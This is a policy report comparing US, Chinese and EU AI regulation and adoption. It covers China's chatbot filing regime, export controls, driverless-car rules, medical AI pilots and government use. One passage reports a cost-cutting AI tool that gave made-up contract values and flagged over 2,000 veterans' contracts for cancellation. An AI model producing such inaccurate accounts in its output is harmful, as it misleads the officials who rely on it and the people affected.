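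State laws flourished where Trump's order allowed them and shrank in one area that he attacked, broad protection against discrimination. This suggests that federal pressure had some effect. But we can't separate the effect of the race with China from that of the administration's other reasons, because the same order included all of them. A more informative comparison would be with a technology that industry lobbied over just as hard but in which China was not a serious competitor. Records of what officials said privately about particular bills, such as Utah's, would be better still.

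The evidence suggests that talk of a race gave the administration a respectable reason to attack state laws, and that the attack probably prevented a few rules. Utah's bill is the most likely example. But states kept legislating, and the administration failed to persuade the Senate. Developers of frontier models, where the incentive to race should be strongest, faced more rules at the end of 2026 than two years earlier. Some came from the states and some from the administration, which had promised to leave developers alone.

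## What China has done about AI rules, with the European Union as a check

A race to the bottom requires both governments to lower their standards, so the American record means little without a comparison to China's. The Chinese government has kept adding binding AI rules since 2022, and companies there must clear most public chatbots with regulators before release, which no American law requires. But China also weakened its main rule on generative AI, which produces text or images, before the rule took effect in 2023. It has not yet passed the comprehensive AI law that officials keep promising.

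### The rules so far

China mostly regulates AI one type at a time, through measures that government agencies can issue without a vote in the legislature. The first major measure, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Platforms that dispatch delivery riders must protect the riders' rights when software allocates their orders and sets their pay. Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of their algorithms with the government.

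Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They require labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video that could mislead people. If a service lets users edit a person's face or voice, that person must consent.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe them as the country's first binding regulation of generative AI. The measures apply only to services for the public, while the two earlier rules also cover services for businesses.

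Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-made content with a visible label and with hidden data in the file. An amended Cybersecurity Law with provisions on AI came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Those general provisions promise state support for AI research and computing, along with ethical standards and closer monitoring of risks.

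China's newest rules concern chatbots that imitate people, such as virtual companions. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. American states were passing laws on companion chatbots at about the same time, for similar reasons.

None of these rules took effect in 2024, so China's rule-making slowed. It picked up again in 2025 and 2026, when people in Washington were talking most about a race.

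### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The process works roughly as follows:

1. **The company works out which procedure applies.** If it has built, fine-tuned or deployed its own model, it needs a full filing with the national internet regulator. If its app simply calls on a model that another company has already filed, it only has to register with the local regulator. A tool that only its own employees use generally needs neither, according to Sabio, in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies.
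2. **It tests the model, or hires someone to do so.** A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set that it ought to answer.
3. **It applies through its local internet regulator.** For a full filing, the application then goes to the national regulator, which works with other government departments.
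4. **The regulator adds the service to a public list.** Only then can the company offer it to the public.
5. **The company displays the details.** The app has to show the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

Despite its name, China's filing requirement for generative AI services works much like a licence. Apple completed its filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices, on 8 July 2026, nearly two years after launching them in the United States. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reported that the features still had no public launch date in China. The filing rules probably account for only part of the delay, since Apple was also arranging to use a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

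By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The totals on 30 June were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). New filings rose only slightly, from 120 in May and June to 124 in July and August and 133 in September and October. New registrations more than tripled, from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October.

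ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these totals count services, and one company may file several, so they do not measure how many models or developers China has. They also leave out applications that failed. The steady flow of registrations suggests that regulators are not cutting off the supply of new products, but companies may have learned to pass a demanding test, or the test may be easy.

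### How the 2023 measures changed

The regulator published a draft of the generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final text in July. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Stop the model from producing it again within three months | Stop producing it, remove it and report it |
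| Security assessment | All services for the public | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or suspension or termination of the service | Suspension, with no fines |
| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Inspections | Describe the data and algorithms | Hand over the data and algorithms themselves |

Most of these changes eased the rules for companies. Removing the fines mattered least, because 100,000 yuan was then worth about $14,000, a trivial sum for a large technology company, and regulators could still punish companies under other laws. The change to the training data rule mattered more. No company that trains a model on text from the internet could guarantee that all of it was accurate, so the draft might have made every large chatbot illegal.

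The final text also made some rules stricter. It gave inspectors the power to demand the data and algorithms, and it made users responsible for the content they create. It covers foreign services that people in China can reach, and the regulator can have those services blocked.

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that China made only two substantive concessions: it dropped the requirement that every service be licensed and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. That understates the change, since China also dropped a ban on profiling, which left users with less protection. But Abiri is right that the duties on political content and security survived.

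### The missing AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promises to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws listed for submission to the legislature is an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In March, the legislature had promised only "further research" on the subject in its annual report, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026).

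Officials sounded more urgent as the year went on. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that in July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the law and said that AI should be a horse that runs both fast and steadily. On 3 November another official at the commission, Wang Ruomeng, repeated the promise. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

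Officials have said little in public about why the draft disappeared. Fear of slowing companies down could explain it, but so could disagreement among ministries over what the law should contain. China also has other AI rules, so the delay is weaker evidence of racing than it would be in a country without them. A comprehensive law could even be looser than the measures it replaced, since officials usually describe its purpose as the "healthy development" of AI.

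Wang's November announcement went further than the law. The commission plans safety standards that cover AI from development to use, and companies would have to disclose risks, accidents and security flaws. It also plans transition periods and sandboxes for particular industries to ease the burden, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reported that Bloomberg saw the plan as an attempt to balance growth against the danger of AI escaping control or helping hackers. These measures are only planned, but a government in a race to the bottom would have little reason to announce them.

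### Was the United States the reason?

Officially, the 2023 text was softened to balance development and security. Article 3 of the final measures says that the state puts equal emphasis on both and will use "effective measures" to encourage innovation. The newsletter Pekingnology describes the changes as an effort to avoid stifling useful progress through over-regulation, and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* also describes a rebalancing towards innovation.

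Chinese companies had pushed for this. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other firms commented on the draft, as did research institutes with links to the government, and Sun and Zeng think this feedback explains several of the changes. Control over the measures also shifted. The internet regulator, which mainly polices content, wrote the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final version. They included the science ministry and the state planning agency, which have more interest in the industry's growth.

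Rivalry with the United States is part of the background. The final text encourages Chinese companies to develop their own chips and software and to share computing power. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) links the sharing to American limits on chip sales, which had made advanced processors scarce in China, but it attributes the lighter burden on companies to consultation with industry.

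Abiri gives rivalry a bigger role. He argues that Chinese leaders see AI as a contest for national survival and "pare back any restraint that might slow deployment". He also cites Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But even if the rules have that effect, it doesn't prove that the government wrote them for that reason. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from speeches and successive drafts, because its internal debates are secret.

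His argument also doesn't fit the timing, because in 2023 the United States had no binding federal rules on chatbots for China to undercut. Even after the changes, a Chinese company had to do far more than an American one before releasing a chatbot. Chinese regulators may have worried that the draft would leave their companies further behind OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT a few months earlier. That would be a competitive motive, but a government that only wanted useful chatbots for its own economy would also have had good reason to drop an impossible demand.

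Competition with America plausibly contributed to China's softening of its AI rules in 2023, though pressure from companies is better documented. China also softened them only once. When the United States turned against regulation in 2025, China added the labelling rule instead of making the further cuts that a race to the bottom would have required.

### Censorship and safety

Much of what makes Chinese AI regulation strict is its control of political content, which has nothing to do with accidents. The 2023 measures require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. A chatbot's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, protects the Communist Party but doesn't help a patient who has been misdiagnosed.

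The 31 risks listed in the 2024 technical standard show roughly what mix of concerns the rules cover. Eight concern national security, socialist values and other forbidden content such as violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to demanding uses such as medical information. Accuracy is clearly not the system's main focus, although a count of categories doesn't measure how much effort testers put into each.

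The exemption for internal use leaves an even larger gap. A hospital that gives a language model to its own doctors does not have to file it under the 2023 measures, although other health rules may apply. So the best-known part of Chinese AI regulation covers many harmless chatbots but exempts some uses where a mistake could kill someone.

China's strict filing rules are evidence against a race to the bottom, but they are poor evidence for the local-harm argument, which holds that accidents at home are what restrain a government. The Party wants to control what people can say and read whether or not America regulates AI, so it has a reason to keep checks before release even if they slow companies down.

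Other Chinese rules fit that argument better. In August 2026, legislators began reviewing a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The protections for delivery riders and for people who depend on companion chatbots also address harms within China that have little to do with politics. The November plan for disclosing accidents would go further, if the government carries it out.

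*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, line by line, for passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. It found strong or moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and both sides wanted AI systems to be reliable and transparent. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump repealed Biden's AI policies, and a document that mentions a risk may do nothing about it. Still, the finding counts against the idea that Chinese policy is only about censorship.

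### Keeping the strongest models at home

Chinese companies have won customers around the world by releasing open-weight models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered unreleased models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had added to Beijing's worries, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

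On 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
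- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

The first threshold is the same as the one in California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing required. Four Chinese models had passed the second threshold, and the third could cover many more because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, for models trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.

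The draft has large exceptions. It does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a connection to their own software. Technology that is already public is also exempt, and most open-source exports would get automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out their next models before the rule becomes final. Consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared.

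The ministry justified the controls on safety grounds. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists or criminals could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and said that oversight would keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The exception for websites and apps makes some sense, because a company can watch for hackers on its own service and cut them off, but can't control a model they have downloaded.

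Safety cannot be the whole explanation, because the same draft restricts solar technology and gene therapies, where China wants to protect a commercial lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the controls on frontier models and chip designs mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber capabilities mainly protect the state. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of geopolitical competition with Washington. The columnist Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so.

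Some companies have already become more careful. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft probably contributed, but it was not the only cause. Z.ai had carried out security reviews of an open model in August, two months before the draft appeared, and researchers reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers cannot download for free.

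China's response to powerful models thus resembles Washington's order to Anthropic in June, since both countries now treat rivalry as a reason to restrict the best models. Like that order, the draft is directed abroad. It does not regulate how a Chinese bank or hospital may use a model, and Beijing is pressing businesses to adopt AI quickly under its AI Plus plan.

The two governments also agreed in September to exchange views on AI's risks and to contact each other about incidents. The agreement doesn't restrict either side, but a channel for reporting incidents could make a false rumour less likely to start the kind of race the trust dilemma describes.

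### Why Europe delayed its AI Act

The European Union (EU) is a useful comparison because it has softened its AI rules though it is not a leading contender to build the most powerful AI. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, was due to impose strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing these duties until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

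The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires companies to manage risks and keep their systems accurate, but they need standards to know what that means in practice. Europe's standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the law. This problem was real, and it would have existed even if China and the United States had no AI industry.

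Companies had been asking for a delay for months. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first but changed its position four months later. Its proposal also included concessions that late standards do not explain, such as dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

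Competition with other powers was also part of the case. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in an influential 2024 report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and that its technology rules were partly to blame. In April 2025 the Commission published a document saying it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, which Abiri cites as a sign of the same competitive thinking. The United States added to the pressure when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

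The best explanation for the postponement is that the standards were not ready. Industry pressure and fear of falling behind help explain why the Commission went further. That fear was mainly about growth and investment, and a postponement with a fixed end date is a mild response to it. The Commission also kept the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. A government outside the main rivalry can ease its rules because of company pressure and missed deadlines, so similar changes in Washington or Beijing do not prove that the two are racing each other.

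## How quickly AI is being put to use, and whether safety rules are giving way

A government can race without changing its AI laws, by pushing AI into hospitals and ministries before anyone has tested it properly. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no such "rush to adopt AI haphazardly". Since then, people in the United States and China have taken up chatbots very quickly. Whether they have done so haphazardly depends on what they use the AI for.

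### Many users, few hours

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That was up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). About three quarters of users ask it questions. Nearly half make or edit pictures and videos with it, and a third use it for summaries, minutes and presentations, according to Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* (2026).

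In the United States, 62 percent of people used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Nearly nine in ten of those users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day, or about 15 percent of Americans. Because the American and Chinese surveys define users differently, the gap between 62 percent and China's figure of just over 50 percent is too small to show which country is ahead.

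Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that by October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said they had, as did 23.3 percent of those with one to four. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 88 percent for the organisations it covers, also based on a survey. The Census Bureau's figures are the best guide to ordinary American businesses, because most are small and surveys of executives tend to miss small firms.

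The Census figures are easy to misread because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. In September 2025, when it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", about 12 percent of the largest firms reported using AI. When it asked about AI used in any business function, the share was about 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October. Adoption by large firms therefore grew quickly, by about a third in eight months, but did not triple in a year.

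That growth also makes some reports of stalled AI adoption look premature. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* noted that the old Census measure had fallen slightly in late 2025. It also cited a survey in which 12.1 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6 percent a year later.

The only comparable figure for China, which Ekonomist takes from the state newspaper *China Daily*, is that over 30 percent of large manufacturers use AI. It does not distinguish between a factory that lets AI control a furnace and one whose sales office uses it to translate emails.

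Most users are not relying on AI for much. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives who used AI averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Google (2026) found from its own records that in the typical occupation with any AI use, people used AI for only 21 percent of the tasks. Google sells AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate how much people use it.

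### Is that fast?

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about half the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* adds that electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households, and the telephone took about six.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons mislead because a household that wanted electricity had to wait for a power line and pay for wiring, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They prefer to measure how many hours people spend using AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

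Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called the spread of AI through the economy "surprisingly slow" in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* (2026). Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, went further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) and called the pattern of adoption boring.

Both sides are describing real trends, since people have tried AI very quickly but organisations have been slower to rebuild their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about the jobs that matter most here, those where a mistake can ruin or kill someone.

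A review of about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child, found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail outside the laboratory. Self-driving cars show why adoption takes so long. A chess program can improve by playing millions of games against itself in a few hours, but self-driving cars took two decades because they had to improve on real roads, where each round of learning can hurt someone.

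Critics reply that professionals already use AI in risky work, often citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using it. Narayanan and Kapoor found that much of this use was transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent of the doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a sensible use, since even an unreliable assistant can catch an error.

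Those figures are old, and the argument has a weakness. Safety checks on medical devices apply to products that companies sell for medical use, but a doctor or accountant can open a general chatbot without asking anyone. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American business owners who had been through its training programme. Of those who used AI, 74 percent had no formal policy on how their employees could use it, although 42 percent used it for financial analysis and planning, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). That is fairly haphazard, but we would expect the same of any cheap and useful product in a country with no foreign rival.

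### What changed in official policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that talk of a race was mainly about building models went out of date within months. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that large organisations were adopting AI too slowly. It singled out health care and listed complicated regulation among the causes. A month later China's State Council published its AI Plus plan, with numerical targets for adoption.

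Both governments now want faster AI adoption. To tell whether they are racing, we need to know whether they relaxed safety rules to speed it up, whether they gave the other country as the reason, and whether accidents made them stricter again. The answers differ between driverless cars, medicine and government offices.

| | Were safety rules relaxed? | Was the rival given as the reason? | Did an accident lead to tighter rules? |
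|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, US | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes in California, but not nationally |
| Driverless cars, China | No, mostly tightened | No | Yes |
| Medicine, US | Yes, in part | Not for specific rules | No |
| Medicine, China | No, but existing rules left a large gap | No | No |
| Government, US | Slightly | Only in general terms | No |
| Government, China | No | Only in general terms | No |

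### Driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor use American self-driving car companies to argue that carelessness is bad for business. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry. Uber gave up its self-driving unit after a fatal crash in Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of withholding part of the video of the crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

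Tesla is the least clear case. Critics have long accused it of using customers to test unfinished software, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much this would hurt the company. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. In October federal regulators began investigating nearly 2.9 million of its cars over traffic violations such as running red lights. But Tesla had launched a robotaxi service in Texas that summer, and it ended the year as the world's most valuable carmaker. Four companies are too few to prove much, but they suggest that lax safety ruins a company mainly when a regulator is willing to take away its licence.

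The federal government became less demanding in 2025. On 24 April the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, announced a new framework for automated vehicles and declared that America was "in a race with China to out-innovate". The framework came with specific changes:

- Companies got five days instead of one to report a serious crash.
- They no longer had to report some minor crashes involving driver-assistance systems, in which a human is still supposed to watch the road.
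- American-made test vehicles became eligible for an exemption from federal design standards that had previously covered only imported ones.

In September 2025 the department announced plans to rewrite some of those standards for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

This is the clearest case in either country of an official naming the rival while loosening a safety rule on civilian AI.

But the changes were modest. Some of the design standards concern windscreen wipers and gear levers, which serve little purpose in a driverless car. Crash reporting continued, and safety remained the first of the framework's three stated principles. Regulators also kept acting on individual failures. After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Texas and Georgia, the company recalled its software in December 2025. When one of its cars hit a child near a school in California the following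 month, federal investigators opened an investigation.

It is also doubtful that rivalry with China required any of this. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans Chinese-linked software from connected cars sold in the United States from the 2027 model year, so Waymo faced little competition from Chinese robotaxis in Phoenix. The competition is in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, where Chinese companies already run robotaxis. Faster testing at home might help American companies there. But domestic carmakers wanted the exemptions anyway, and they cited China to support a request they had made before.

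Congress could loosen the rules much further. In February 2026 a House subcommittee advanced a bill that would let a company put 90,000 exempted vehicles on the road each year instead of 2,500. The bill would also introduce a federal requirement that companies produce a "safety case", a documented argument that their vehicles are safe. California, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Since July 2026 its police have been able to issue a notice to a company whose driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, there was no driver for them to ticket.

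China's carmakers were also racing each other to offer driver assistance. In February 2025 BYD, the country's largest electric-car maker, announced that it would put its driver-assistance system in nearly all its models at no extra charge, including one that cost less than $10,000. Rivals hurried to match it, and advertisements increasingly implied that the cars could drive themselves.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on a motorway in Anhui province with driver assistance on when it approached a lane closed for roadworks. The system gave a warning and began to slow the car, and the driver took over, but a few seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour. The crash killed all three people in the car, who were university students.

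The industry ministry summoned about 60 representatives of the car industry on 16 April. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for systems that need an attentive driver, and to stop testing unfinished features on customers through software updates. In September it published draft compulsory national standards, planned for 2027, that would require cars to check that drivers are holding the wheel and watching the road.

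The crash was probably not the only cause of the April measures, because the ministry had already issued stricter rules on software updates in February, a month earlier. But the speed and content of the measures fit the local-harm argument very closely. A visible product killed people in China, its maker was widely known, and the government restrained a whole industry that it hopes will dominate the world.

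Officials still allowed the technology to proceed. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two car models that can take over driving completely in limited conditions. One was approved only for traffic jams in Chongqing, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the other for some Beijing roads, at up to 80. The planned revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give such vehicles a permanent legal basis.

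In spring 2025, within eight days of Beijing tightening its rules, Washington eased its own in the name of beating China. If the two governments had been in a race to the bottom, Duffy's announcement should have put pressure on Beijing to relax its rules, but Beijing went on to propose the draft standards five months later.

### Medicine

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, free for anyone to download. By early March, at least 300 Chinese hospitals had started using the company's models, some to support diagnosis and treatment decisions. This is the best counterexample to the claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

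Zeng and colleagues, medical researchers including the head of Tsinghua University's medical school, asked in the American medical journal *JAMA* in April 2025 whether this was "too fast, too soon". They warned that the models could produce plausible but wrong answers and that doctors might rely on them too heavily. They also worried about security because hospitals often ran the model on their own computers. This kept patients' records in the building but left each hospital to defend itself against hackers.

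The hospitals could install a free model without asking the internet regulator because internal tools are exempt from filing, so no regulator had to relax a rule. There is little sign that they did it to beat America. National pride in DeepSeek and officials' enthusiasm surely helped, but a free model that was expected to save overworked doctors time would have appealed to hospitals in any country.

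"Using DeepSeek" can also mean very little, since a hospital counts as an adopter whether it connects the model to its appointment desk or lets it read scans. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* reports that an Elsevier survey of clinicians found that use of AI for any particular clinical activity remained quite low. The count of 300 hospitals shows that installation was fast, but not how many patients got a diagnosis that a doctor had not properly checked.

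China has kept a firm rule where medical AI could do the most harm. National regulations from 2022 on online medical care forbid AI to replace a doctor or generate prescriptions automatically. Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, during the DeepSeek boom. In November 2025, the health authorities set a goal of bringing AI to almost all local clinics by 2030, but as an aid to doctors.

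Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs, which China forbids. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could act alone. In October the state let a second company, Nolla Health, use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then review a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels.

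Both pilots relax a safety rule, because a licensed person normally has to make these decisions. But the state was quite methodical, starting with low-risk drugs and removing the human checks in stages, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do. The thresholds are open to criticism, since a harm that affects one patient in 2,000 would probably not show up among the first 500. Utah's main motive was to make care cheaper and easier for its residents.

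In January 2026 the federal Food and Drug Administration also issued guidance that narrowed the range of software it reviews as a medical device. A program that gives a doctor a single recommendation can now avoid review if only one option makes clinical sense and the doctor can check the reasoning. The agency presented this as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and help innovators. The White House's complaint about slow adoption in health care appears in a plan to win the AI race, so rivalry is part of the context, but nobody has shown that it determined the content of the guidance.

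Neither country has had a medical equivalent of the Xiaomi crash. The tools may be reasonably safe, but a bad diagnosis is also much harder to notice than a wrecked car. Patients die of sepsis in hospitals that use no AI, so it takes a careful study to find out whether software made things worse. Medicine is therefore a harder test of the local-harm argument than driving is.

### Government offices

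China's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims for new "smart terminals", AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

A numerical target for adoption could lead to carelessness, because officials who have to report 70 percent will choose a measure that lets them. But the plan never clearly defined the adoption rate. If it means the share of people who use generative AI, China may need little extra effort to reach the target. Its users rose from about 43 to 50 percent of the population in the first half of 2026, and at that pace they would pass 70 percent by the end of 2027.

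The plan also tells officials to guard against invented answers and discrimination by AI. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning agency issued more detailed warnings, telling government departments to use large models only as assistants, to have people check the results, and to keep state secrets out of them. They also warned against "digital formalism", or installing systems for show, evidently because they thought some offices were doing this. The Futian district of Shenzhen, one of the keenest adopters, had announced 70 "AI employees" in February 2025, though its rules assigned each one a human guardian responsible for its work.

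In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang writes that once Beijing declares a technology strategically important, local governments, banks, companies and research institutes all come under pressure to move in the same direction. China's national strategy is partly about rivalry with America, but the instructions to government offices are mostly about better services and growth.

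The Trump administration has pushed its own agencies almost as hard. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told them to remove barriers to using AI, in line with an order that aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That summer OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar a year. In September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask an AI system about federal services. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that the site covers services with more than 100,000 users a year. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the administration plans to add passport renewal and enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*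 (2026).

On paper, the April 2025 memorandum kept most of the Biden administration's requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that an agency mainly relies on for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. Senior officials can grant waivers, as they could under Biden.

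Practice was sometimes much worse. In 2025 a member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the tool read only the opening pages of each contract and often gave a made-up value for it, listing some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as unnecessary. The department said that its staff reviewed the results, and the tool's author told ProPublica that nobody should simply do what his code recommended.

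ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation, which is responsible for the safety of aircraft, pipelines and driverless cars, planned to draft regulations with Gemini. According to meeting notes, its top lawyer told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule, saying, "We want good enough."

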